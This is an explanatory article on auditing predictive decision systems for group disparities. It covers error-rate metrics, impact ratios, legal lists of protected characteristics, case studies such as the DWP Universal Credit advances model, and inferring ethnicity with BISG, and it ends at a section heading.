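# Identifying affected groups and measuring subgroup impact in audits of predictive decision systems

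## What does an audit by group compare?

A predictive decision system combines a statistical model that scores people on a predicted outcome with the rule or person that turns the score into a decision. Banks use such systems to predict who will repay a loan, employers to pick applicants for interview, hospitals to choose patients for extra care, and welfare agencies to choose which claims to check for fraud. All of these systems make mistakes. An audit by group compares decisions and mistakes across groups, such as women and men or older and younger claimants, to see whether one group fares worse.

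*Examining the Black Box*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's British guide to assessing algorithms, traces the term "audit", as applied to algorithms, to two practices. Social scientists sent employers identical job applications under different names and compared the replies, and financial auditors checked a company's books to see whether it had followed the rules. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 341 academic studies of AI auditing and defined an audit broadly enough to cover both practices, as an independent assessment of a particular system against stated expectations, made to hold someone accountable. "Independent" means separate from the engineers who built the system, though the auditors may work for the same company.

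### From a person's data to a decision

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system that follows the usual chain from data to score to decision. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. According to the official public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model uses data from the claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. Requests that it classes as high risk (in most systems, those with a score above a set threshold) go to a member of staff, who approves or refuses the payment. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests, so current decisions may be used to train it in the future.

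*Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023), a guide written for the European Data Protection Board, divides this loop into eight steps, from the world to the data and eventually from the decision back to the world. A group can be disadvantaged at any step.

Some people are missing from the data an audit uses. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, which searches a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and sends shortlists to employers. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but almost none appeared in the agency's records, which contained about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. They may never have registered, or someone may have removed them when cleaning the file; it is impossible to tell which from the data. Comparing shortlisting rates would not have revealed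 the gap in either case, because a rate cannot be calculated for people who have no records.

Differences between groups can also depend on what the data record about people and what the model learns from those records. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes two engineers with similar problems. One finds that a smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, and she reduces the problem by adding photographs of women. Her colleague has a model that rarely rates women as suitable for a job, but adding more women to his data changes nothing. His model had learned from skewed ratings that people had given to candidates, and the added data contained the same skew. Because the same symptom can have different causes, an auditor has good reason to examine the whole process, from data collection to prediction, before recommending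 a repair. Suresh and Guttag also warn about fitting one model to groups that differ. Men and women with the same illness can have different symptoms, and a single model may suit neither sex, or only the one with more patients in the data.

The threshold matters separately from the score. Two groups can have the same average score but very different shares of people above the threshold if one group's scores are more spread out. An agency that lowers its threshold to catch more fraud may therefore flag many more people from one group and few more from the other, without changing the model.

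A person often makes further decisions after the threshold is applied. In Barcelona, an analyst chose the search terms and drew up the shortlist without written criteria or a record of the reasons. The platform let analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. DWP takes more care at this stage. Its staff do not see the risk score or know that the model picked the case, and they receive some control cases mixed in with the high-risk ones.

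The last link is what happens to people afterwards. An honest claimant whom the DWP model flags is typically paid one day later than otherwise. People affected by other systems might lose a job or go months without income. What happens afterwards also produces the recorded outcome, so an agency that investigates only the claims it flags will not learn how much fraud it missed among the rest.

### Two groups in a fraud check

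In an invented example, a benefits agency screens 10,000 claims for fraud and later learns whether each one was fraudulent, which real agencies almost never do. Group A has 8,000 claims, of which 800 are fraudulent, and the system flags 960. Group B has 2,000 claims, of which 400 are fraudulent, and the system flags 480. In each group, half of the flagged claims are fraudulent.

Each claim is either fraudulent or legitimate, and the system either flags it or leaves it alone. That gives four cells for each group.

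| Group A | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 480 | 960 |
| Not flagged | 320 | 6,720 | 7,040 |
| Total | 800 | 7,200 | 8,000 |

| Group B | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 160 | 1,360 | 1,520 |
| Total | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

A false positive is a legitimate claim that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it misses. Group A has 480 of the former and 320 of the latter. Nearly every figure in an audit is one of these cells, or a sum of them, divided by a total. For group A the basic ones are:

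- **Selection rate**, the share of the group that receives the favourable decision. In a fraud check the favourable decision is to be left alone, so the rate is 7,040 / 8,000, or 88%. (In hiring it would be the share who get the interview or the job.)
- **Base rate**, the share of the group that has the predicted outcome: 800 / 8,000, or 10%.
- **False positive rate**, the share of legitimate claims that the system wrongly flags: 480 / 7,200, or 6.7%.
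- **False negative rate**, the share of fraudulent claims that it misses: 320 / 800, or 40%.
- **Precision**, the share of flagged claims that really are fraudulent: 480 / 960, or 50%.

Most confusion about these figures starts with their denominators. The 480 wrongly flagged claims are 6.7% of group A's legitimate claims and 50% of the group's flagged claims. Both percentages are correct, but an agency that wants to look good will quote the 6.7%, while its critics will quote the 50%.

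### How overall accuracy hides a badly served group

Developers most often advertise accuracy, the share of all claims that the system gets right. Here the system classifies 7,200 claims correctly in group A (480 caught and 6,720 left alone) and 1,600 in group B (240 caught and 1,360 left alone). Its overall accuracy is therefore 8,800 out of 10,000, or 88%.

Split by group, accuracy is 90% for A and 80% for B, so a claim from group B is twice as likely to get the wrong answer. The overall figure barely registers this because it is an average weighted by size:

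0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%

The smaller a group is, the less its error rate affects overall accuracy. Suppose group B contains a subgroup with 200 claims, and the system is wrong about half of them. Those 100 errors lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point, from 89% to 88%.

Accuracy has another weakness, unrelated to group size. If the agency switched the system off and flagged nobody, it would be right about all 8,800 legitimate claims and wrong about the 1,200 fraudulent ones, so its accuracy would again be 88%. Half of the system's flags are wrong, so for each fraud it catches, it also puts one honest claimant under suspicion. The two cancel out in the accuracy figure, even though the claimant probably wouldn't agree that catching a fraud makes up for being wrongly suspected.

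Totals can hide differences in decisions as well as in errors. In Barcelona, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Galdón-Clavell then broke down the shortlists and found gaps that a check of the totals alone would have missed. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, but for jobs paying less than €15,000 there was no significant difference. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.00% and 11.87%, while for part-time jobs women were shortlisted at a slightly higher rate than men. These figures do not contradict the near-equal totals, because shortlisting and hiring are different stages. The cause of the gaps cannot be determined without data on qualifications.

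### Different decisions, different errors, unlawful decisions

People who argue about whether a system is "biased" are often answering different questions. One is whether the system selects people from some groups more often than others. An auditor can answer this by comparing selection rates, without knowing who was actually committing fraud. Another is whether the system makes more errors for one group. Answering this requires the true outcomes, and the answer can depend on which error rate the auditor picks. A third is whether a difference is unlawful, which an auditor can't determine from rates alone.

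DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment published in July 2025, contains material on all three. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 to staff 2.80 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, but the older group's referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. A referral counted as correct if the member of staff refused the payment.

The model referred people who were not UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its referrals were correct about equally often for both groups, at a ratio of 0.97. Because a similar share of referrals was wrong in each group, the higher referral rate meant that the model wrongly referred more than twice as large a share of all requests from people who were not UK nationals.

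DWP nevertheless saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it. It reasoned that a person makes every decision, that legitimate claimants wait a median of one extra day, and that the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as a random check. These reasons may justify the differences between groups, but they don't reduce them. The department was also judging its own system, and a court could disagree.

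US law separates two kinds of discrimination. *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, defines disparate treatment as intentional harm because of a protected characteristic, meaning a trait such as race, sex or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral does disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group, regardless of intent. If the invented agency added points to a claim because the claimant belonged to a protected group, that would be disparate treatment, even if the final rates were equal. If it added points for a recent change of address, and one group moved house more often, that could be disparate impact. A gap in the figures is not enough to win such a case. The briefing gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet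 tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer may reply that workers have to reach the shelves, and the applicants may answer that a step stool would do. British and EU law have a similar claim, called indirect discrimination.

Disparate impact is under political attack in the United States. In June 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) issued an opinion under which an employer only has to show that its practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The opinion does not bind the courts and, as Djuric (2026) points out in *US federal*, cannot protect employers from liability.

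### Who audits, and what they can see

To fill in the four cells, an auditor needs to know each person's group, the decision made about them and their true outcome. Few auditors have all three, and which ones they have depends mostly on their relationship to the system.

| Auditor | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Code, training data, test results | What customers do with the scores, and what happens to people later |
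| Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Its own applicants and decisions, sometimes outcomes | The inner workings of a model it bought |
| Hired auditor | Whatever the client holds and agrees to share | Anything outside the contract or withheld by a vendor |
| Regulator | Whatever its legal powers let it demand | Systems that nobody has brought to its notice |
| Outsider | Published records, released documents, answers to test inputs | Code, and the full set of decisions and outcomes |

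Birhane and colleagues distinguish auditors mainly by whether they have a contract with the organisation under audit. Internal auditors do, and they include hired firms as well as staff. Without a contract, external auditors have trouble getting information and risk retaliation when they publish.

Auditors working under contract can still lack access to parts of a system. The Barcelona audit had five years of the agency's records, but neither the auditors nor the agency, which used TalentClue every day, could see its ranking method. The funding also limited the work to bias and fairness, so the audit did not measure privacy. DWP built its model without a third party and deploys it, but its fairness assessment could measure only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the claimants the model flagged had answered the optional equality questions. Outsiders have far less information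 because the department does not publish the model's architecture, its training data or how often it is used.

The Ada Lovelace Institute expects a full inspection to need either statutory powers or the operator's cooperation, so regulators with those powers are in a better position to carry one out. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, took up concerns that the DWP model discriminated by nationality. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (IMA, 2026) records that the IMA sought assurance from the department and closed the case in August 2026 with no further action.

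Outsiders have had to work harder to get less information. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used a freedom of information request to obtain an 11-page internal analysis from February 2024. The analysis showed significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, also obtained internal documents. Its *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

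An outsider can sometimes audit a system without documents by supplying the inputs. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran their own labelled photographs through face-analysis products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found that the products misclassified gender most often for darker-skinned women. A year later, all three companies had released versions with smaller gaps between groups. This method works when anyone can submit a photograph and see the result, but the public can't submit test cases to a welfare agency's fraud model.

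## Who is affected, and how should they be divided into groups?

The invented fraud check began with 10,000 claims already sorted into group A and group B. In a real audit, the auditor must decide whose records to include, whether to count claims or people, which traits define a group, and which group to compare the others with. Any of these choices can change the audit's result, even when the system's decisions stay the same.

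### People the system never scored

The people the system scored are the easiest to audit because they are all in the file, but they don't include anyone who gave up before finishing the claim form. Suppose the agency's form is long and available only in English. In group A, 8,800 people start it and 8,000 finish, while in group B 2,500 start and 2,000 finish. Among people who finish, 88% of group A and 76% of group B are not selected for a check. Among people who start, 80% of group A and 61% of group B finish the form without being selected for a check.

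The agency might object, correctly, that the model did not cause the problems with the form. An auditor testing only the model can reasonably leave the form out. But if the question is whether the agency serves both groups equally well, the denominator should include the people who gave up on the form.

People who never opened the form are harder to count. An auditor needs an outside estimate of how many people in each group qualify, just as the Barcelona audit needed labour-force figures to show that people over 55 were missing. Some people who never applied may still have a legal claim. Under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a practice can be indirect discrimination if it "puts, or would put" people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and "or would put" can cover someone who did not apply because the practice would have ruled them out.

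A system can also harm the people it leaves out. If a model fast-tracks simple claims, people it cannot score wait in the slow queue. Canadian federal departments must state what share of their clients a system will cover and whether exclusion could harm the rest, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

Decisions also affect people who did not apply for anything, such as claimants' children. The invented system wrongly flags 480 claims in group A and 240 in group B. If those claimants have an average of 0.5 children in group A and 1.5 in group B, 240 children in group A and 360 in group B are left waiting for the money, even though group A has twice as many wrongly flagged claimants.

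The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, tells auditors in its *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* to map the communities that a system affects, both directly and indirectly, and not to confuse them with its users. Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, in *Community-led AI Audits*, give the example of CV-screening software, where the user is a human resources officer and the people harmed may be applicants from ethnic minorities.

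The affected population can also be wider than the protected group. Suppose the agency adds points to claims from a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one ethnic minority. White residents' claims there get the extra points too. Since January 2024, the *Equality Act 2010* has allowed those residents to bring a legal claim if the practice puts them at substantively the same disadvantage as their minority neighbours.

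### Claims, people or households

So far, each person has made only one claim. Now suppose that group B's 2,000 claims came from 1,600 people, 400 of whom claimed twice. The system flagged 480 of these claims, which came from 440 people, 40 of whom had both claims flagged. The 1,600 people live in 1,000 households, 400 of which include someone the system flagged. In group A, 8,000 people made one claim each. They live in 6,000 households, 900 of which include someone the system flagged. No household has members from both groups.

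Auditors often summarise such differences with an **impact ratio**, which is one group's selection rate divided by the comparison group's. Here, a group's selection rate is the share of its members who are left alone.

| Unit of count | Flagged in group A | Flagged in group B | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 960 of 8,000 (12%) | 480 of 2,000 (24%) | 76 / 88 = 0.86 |
| People | 960 of 8,000 (12%) | 440 of 1,600 (27.5%) | 72.5 / 88 = 0.82 |
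| Households | 900 of 6,000 (15%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 60 / 85 = 0.71 |

The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower rate of favourable decisions for one group, whatever the intent. With the same flags, the agency passes this rule if it counts claims but fails if it counts households.

The right unit depends on the harm. If each flag means an afternoon of paperwork for the claimant, the auditor should count claims. If a single flag puts someone on a watch list, people are the better unit, and if it stops the money that a family lives on, households are. Someone who claims twice has two chances of being flagged, so a higher rate per person may come from more frequent claims and not from the model. Records may also use a different unit from the one the auditor wants. Each row in the Barcelona data paired a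 candidate with a vacancy, so someone considered for 40 jobs counted 40 times.

### What the legal lists cover

Most auditors first divide the population by the protected characteristics listed in the law that applies to the system. The *Equality Act 2010* names nine: sex, race, age, disability, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, pregnancy and maternity, and being married or in a civil partnership. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, names five: race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights has the longest list of the three, and it is open-ended because the article forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" those it names. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law.

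| | Equality Act (UK) | Title VII (US) | Article 21 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, race, religion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes, as part of sex, since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling | Yes |
| Disability | Yes | No, but another federal law covers it | Yes |
| Age | Yes, any age | No, but another federal law covers workers aged 40 and over | Yes |
| Nationality | Yes, as part of race | No, because national origin does not mean citizenship | In a separate clause, within the scope of the EU treaties |
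| Language | No | No | Yes |
| Property, birth, social origin | No | No | Yes |

The list can vary by type of claim, even within one statute. The British provision on indirect discrimination, the one most relevant to a model that appears neutral, leaves out pregnancy and maternity and so covers eight characteristics.

### Groups that no list names

Neither poverty nor speaking a minority language is a protected characteristic in Britain or under Title VII, though a language rule may be unlawful if it disadvantages people of a particular national origin. An auditor has good reason to add such a group when the system could plausibly disadvantage it. A fraud model that adds points for frequent changes of address is likely to flag poor tenants. An agency that sends its queries only in English will lose replies from people who cannot read them. Complaints from the group are another reason to examine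 it, and so is a harm too serious to overlook.

Some public bodies must already consider poverty. Section 1 of the Equality Act creates a public-sector duty on socio-economic inequality. The duty took effect in Scotland in 2018 and in Wales in 2021, but no government has brought it into force in England (Meers, 2024, *Enacting the Socio-Economic Duty*). The UK government has since announced, in *Time to end class squeamishness*, a new unit on social class whose early priorities include introducing the duty. Canadian agencies use Gender-Based Analysis Plus, which covers economic status, education, geography and language, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

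Auditors can overlook a group that the law names. When Eticas audited facial recognition in the insurance sector, it found that earlier tests had checked how well the software worked for women and people of colour, but not for people whose disabilities affect their appearance.

### Asking people how a system could fail them

An auditor working alone will mostly think of the groups that other auditors have thought of. One way to avoid this is to use an ethical matrix, a table that sets out the people with a stake in a system and their concerns about it. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil uses it at her auditing firm, ORCAA. The firm's audits start with the question "For whom could this fail?", as O'Neil (2023) explains in *Dealing with High Impact AI*, a statement for a US Senate forum. The matrix is based on a framework by the bioethicist Ben Mepham, according to the notes to *Auditing Algorithmic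 Risk*, an article from her firm in MIT Sloan Management Review.

The auditor first establishes who will use the system, on whom and for which decisions, then asks representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them. The answers go into a table with a row for each group and a column for each concern. A subgroup with concerns of its own gets a separate row. The auditor then colours each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. Red means grave harm or a breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow means some worry, and green means none.

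The article, which MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East also published, describes a payments company whose model blocks suspicious transactions and freezes the customer's account. A false flag is a major problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company. A missed fraud harms the company, while honest customers are indifferent. A matrix for the invented benefits agency might look like this:

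| | Wrong flag | Missed fraud | Letters only in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | Red | Green | Green |
| Honest claimants with little English | Red | Green | Red |
| Claimants' children | Red | Green | Yellow |
| The agency | Yellow | Red | Yellow |

The second row, which would not come from any British list of characteristics, covers a harm that happens after the flag. A claimant who can't read the agency's letter may miss the deadline to reply and lose the money, even if the model flags both language groups equally often. The last step in the California State Assembly's *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides on the method, is to develop statistical tests and remedies for the main risks. For this row, the test would be whether flagged honest claimants with little English lose their payments more often than other flagged honest claimants.

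The method depends on good interviews. ORCAA sketched a matrix for Tessa, a chatbot that gave diet advice to people with eating disorders, but presented it as a thought experiment because the firm had not spoken to the people concerned. When ORCAA helped Colorado's regulators with a law on insurance algorithms, it took the rows directly from the characteristics named in the statute, so the matrix added no groups to the legal list. Weighing harms by the number of people affected can also give a small group low priority, unless the auditor gives enough weight to how badly each person would suffer.

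Community-led audits go further by giving affected people a part in designing the audit. Six of the nine steps that Galdon-Clavell and colleagues set out come before anyone collects data. Auditors and community members choose a system together, work out whom it affects, and agree on what to investigate and how. The members may know about quirks in the system's behaviour that are missing from its documentation, and they can reach people who would not talk to a stranger. How much they do later depends on the method. They might help design experiments and then act as test users, or donate data from their ordinary use of a system. In a review of source code, they mostly advise and observe.

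Eticas worked with a community group to audit VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of gender-based violence. The auditors could not obtain the original database of cases, so they used a public record of homicide victims and reached women who had experienced violence through a charity, the Ana Bella Foundation. Women in contact with a charity may differ from those who are not, and a homicide record contains only the worst outcomes. Such evidence can show how a system fails and for whom, but it can't reliably show how often.

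### What official assessments require

Governments have started to make some organisations identify affected groups before they use a system. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of a high-risk AI system. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" in the specific context, and the risks of harm to each. They must also notify the market regulator of the results and update the assessment when something in it changes.

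The Article 27 obligation was due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation in July, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postponed it to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use on that date will be covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Article 27 does not specify how to find the affected groups or require anyone to compare their rates. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European legal non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, warns against treating the assessment as a checklist. It argues that the assessment should inform the decision to use a system, not merely justify that decision afterwards.

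Canada's version is already mandatory and more detailed. Federal departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* when they start designing an automated decision system and again before they use it, and they publish the final results. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risks and 41 about measures to reduce them. Among other things, departments state whether they tested the system on people with combinations of characteristics and with different disabilities, which clients will suffer the most serious effects, and whom they consulted. They must also name any population the system should not be applied to.

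The answers produce a score, and a higher score brings stricter requirements. The scoring gives departments little reason to look hard for affected groups. A department that does not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so not knowing about a risk can keep the risk score down. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 points for protective measures has its risk score reduced by 15%. Only 10 of those points are for consultation, so a department could earn none of them and still get the full reduction by earning the other 67 (87%).

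### Drawing the categories

Once auditors know which traits matter, they have to decide whether to group people by how they describe themselves or by how others see them, since the two don't always agree. A recruiter who reads a name or looks at a photograph reacts to the group they think the person belongs to. The law recognises this to some extent. McKevitt, in *Discrimination law*, notes that British age protection extends to employees whom others perceive as belonging to an age group. If the auditor suspects that a person in the process is prejudiced, perceived identity is the better category. If a model uses only records of addresses and earnings, self-description is usually a better guide to the circumstances behind those records. Many agencies have recorded neither, and an auditor who estimates a person's group from other data introduces new errors.

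Broad labels can hide differences between subgroups. Suppose an employer selects 60% of white applicants and 60% of 1,000 Asian applicants. Among the Asian applicants, it selects 420 of the 600 with Indian backgrounds (70%) and 180 of the 400 with Bangladeshi backgrounds (45%). The impact ratio against white applicants is 1 for Asian applicants as a whole but 0.75 for Bangladeshi applicants. The *Equality Act 2010* allows comparisons at either level, since a racial group can consist of several distinct racial groups.

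Under the Act, people share the characteristic of disability only if they have the same disability, so a single rate for "disabled claimants" combines groups that the law separates, such as blind people and people with depression. An age group can be any age or range of ages, so the auditor chooses the bands. The size of the age gap that DWP found in its referrals depends partly on the bands it chose.

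### Combining characteristics

An auditor who checks race and then sex can still miss a group defined by both. IFOW's *Fair enough?* (2021), a post for the Institute for the Future of Work by the chief auditor of a company called Holistic AI, makes this point about Black women. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply for a job:

| | Women selected | Men selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
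| Black applicants | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 50% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The employer's selection rates are equal by race and by sex, but it selects Black women only two-thirds as often as Black men or white women.

The obvious answer is to check every combination, and the number of combinations grows fast. With 2 sexes, 7 ethnic groups, 4 age bands and disability recorded as yes or no, there are

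2 × 7 × 4 × 2 = 112

cells. Adding one more yes-or-no trait would make 224. An auditor may also want groups that leave some traits open, such as disabled women of any age and ethnicity. Counting one extra "any" option for each trait gives 3 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 360 combinations, or 359 groups after removing the one that contains everybody.

The agency's 10,000 claims would give an average of 89 per cell, but real populations are not spread evenly. If 2% of claimants belong to a particular ethnic group, 10% are disabled, half are women and 15% are in the oldest age band, and if these traits are unrelated, the cell for the oldest disabled women in that group would contain

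10,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.15 = 1.5 claims.

A rate based on one or two claims is not useful, and rates vary by chance even in much larger subgroups. A sensible auditor starts with single traits and adds the combinations that interviews, complaints or earlier research point to. Software can search many of the other combinations. The post for IFOW describes the choice of groups as contentious and expresses doubt that data scientists are the best people to make it. This is a good reason to publish the list of groups and explain why they were chosen.

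British law is behind auditing practice on combinations of characteristics. A section of the Equality Act would let people claim direct discrimination because of a combination of two characteristics, but that section has never come into force. The Labour government promised stronger protection against dual discrimination, but Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a new Race Equality Act?* (2026) found that the government had not formally introduced the legislation by May 2026.

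### Compared with whom?

A rate of 45% is neither high nor low until the auditor compares it with another. Suppose an employer's screening system produces these results for three groups:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Ratio to highest rate | Ratio to largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Second | 5,000 | 2,500 | 50% | 0.83 | 1.00 |
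| Third | 1,000 | 450 | 45% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Against the group with the highest rate, the third group falls below four-fifths. Against the largest group, it is comfortably above.

Under the four-fifths rule, the lowest selection rate must be at least four-fifths of the highest, according to the notes in MIT Sloan Management Review. Because the rule sets the benchmark, the auditor cannot pick a convenient one. Using the highest rate can also reveal a system that favours a small group over everyone else, which a comparison with the largest group may miss if most people do equally badly.

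The highest rate can be an unreliable benchmark. It often belongs to a small group, because small groups' rates vary more by chance. Here, the group with the highest rate has 100 people. If the employer had selected 56 of them instead of 60, the third group's ratio would have been 45 / 56, or 0.804, and the system would have passed. Four decisions about people in another group would have changed the result for 1,000 applicants. The same four decisions in the largest group would change its rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. That stability is the main reason for using the largest group as the benchmark, though its size does not prove that the system treats it well.

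The wording of the *Equality Act 2010* suggests another comparison, between people who share a characteristic and people who do not. The third group would then be compared with the first and second combined. The employer selected 2,560 of those 5,100 applicants, or 50.2%, so the ratio is again 0.90. Pooling everyone else uses all the data, but the largest group dominates the result, and the comparison group changes with each group tested.

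Choosing a comparison group is even harder when characteristics are combined. The Act's section on dual discrimination, which is not in force, compares a person with someone who shares neither characteristic, so it would compare a Black woman with a white man. In the four-group example, the employer selects 40% of Black women and 40% of white men, a ratio of 1. It selects 53% of the 300 applicants who are not Black women, and against that rate the ratio for Black women is 0.75. An auditor who chooses the comparison group after seeing these figures can report either result. It is safer to choose the group before calculating any rates, and to publish the ratios against the alternatives alongside the main one.

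## How can groups be compared when nobody recorded who belongs to them?

After choosing which groups to compare, an auditor needs to know who belongs to each. Suppose the invented benefits agency has a name, an address and a decision for each of its 10,000 claims, but never asked about ethnicity. The auditor can ask claimants for their ethnicity, infer it from the data the agency has, or find another organisation that already has a record of it.

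### Why the records are missing

Sometimes the obstacle is a law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that age and gender are not special categories. A European auditor can therefore usually compare women with men more easily than one ethnic group with another.

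Elsewhere, organisations don't ask people which groups they belong to. Most US states, including California, do not ask for race when people register to vote, according to *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026). Asking costs money, because someone has to add the question, explain it and keep the answers secure. Where the question exists, it is often optional. People skip it because they are in a hurry or fear that the answer will count against them, and an agency that investigates its claimants for fraud can't expect them to trust it much.

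### When some people do not answer

Suppose the agency adds an optional question and 70% of claimants answer it, the minimum response rate DWP sets for its own comparisons.

| | Claims | Flagged | Answered | Flagged among those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 960 (12%) | 6,000 | 720 (12%) |
| Group B | 2,000 | 480 (24%) | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |

The system flags group B twice as often as group A, but among people who answered, it flags both groups at the same rate. In group A, 75% of claimants answered, whether or not the system had flagged them. In group B, 58% of the unflagged claimants answered, but only 25% of the flagged ones did. Perhaps the same history that leads the model to flag people, such as an old dispute with the agency, also makes them wary of the agency's questions.

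The bias comes from the link between answering and being flagged, not from the low response rate itself. If half of group B had answered regardless of the decision, its flag rate among respondents would still be 24%. The auditor can partly check for this link because the agency has decisions for everyone. The system flagged 600 of the 3,000 claimants who did not answer, or 20%, compared with 12% of those who did. This suggests that the respondents are unusual, but it does not show which group the 600 belong to. Reweighting the respondents to match all claimants by age or district helps only if age or district explains why people did not answer. The same problem arises at private companies. For example, missing data on race complicated an audit of the hiring-software firm pymetrics.

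### Inferring ethnicity from a name and an address

When there is no self-reported ethnicity data, US analysts often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The US Census Bureau publishes the ethnic make-up of people with each common surname, and the number of residents from each ethnic group in each small area. BISG combines the two to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group.

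Write r for a group, s for a surname and g for a neighbourhood. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r, s) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

The first factor, P(r | s), is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group. The second, P(g | r, s), is the share of group members with that surname who live in the neighbourhood. The census tables do not contain this second figure. BISG therefore substitutes P(g | r), the share of the whole group who live there, and *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) gives the formula in this form:

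P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / (the sum of the same product over all groups)

For example, a claimant's surname alone might give a 60% probability that they belong to group B and a 40% probability that they belong to group A. Their neighbourhood is home to 1% of all members of group A and 0.25% of all members of group B.

- Group B: 0.60 × 0.0025 = 0.0015
- Group A: 0.40 × 0.0100 = 0.0040
- Probability of B: 0.0015 / (0.0015 + 0.0040) = 27%

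Based on the surname alone, the person was more likely to belong to group B. But members of group A are four times as likely as members of group B to live in this neighbourhood, so the surname and neighbourhood together make group A more likely.

Multiplying by the neighbourhood's own ethnic make-up would be a mistake, because the surname figures already reflect group B's small size and this would count it twice. If the country has 80,000 people in group A and 20,000 in group B, the neighbourhood has 800 from group A and 50 from group B. Using those numbers in the formula would give a probability of only 9% that the person belongs to group B.

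*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a version of BISG for LinkedIn members. In its example, BISG gives someone with the surname Diaz in the Californian postcode 90403 an 81% probability of being Hispanic, 13% of being white and 4% of being Asian or a Pacific Islander.

BISG, which estimates race from surname and address, is valid only if address gives no further information about surname once race is known (*A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*, 2023). This condition fails when a broad racial category includes communities that have different surnames and live in different places. For example, Lee is a surname among White, Black and Asian Americans. In a district with many Indian residents and few Chinese or Korean ones, BISG will assign a person named Lee a higher probability of being Asian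 because many residents are Asian, even though hardly any of them have that surname.

The effect can be large. Suppose the people in group B who have the surname in the worked case come from one close-knit community, and 1% of them live in the neighbourhood rather than 0.25%. The product for group B becomes 0.60 × 0.01 = 0.006, and the probability of belonging to group B rises from 27% to 60%.

The census behind these tables often undercounts minorities, and its surname files omit many minority surnames because they are rare, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). The people in an audit may also differ from their neighbours. Benefit claimants, for example, are not a random sample of a district. Later versions of BISG add first names, or use voter registers to correct for surnames clustering in certain places. These changes can improve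 the probabilities, but the auditor still has to use them to compare groups.

### From probabilities to a gap

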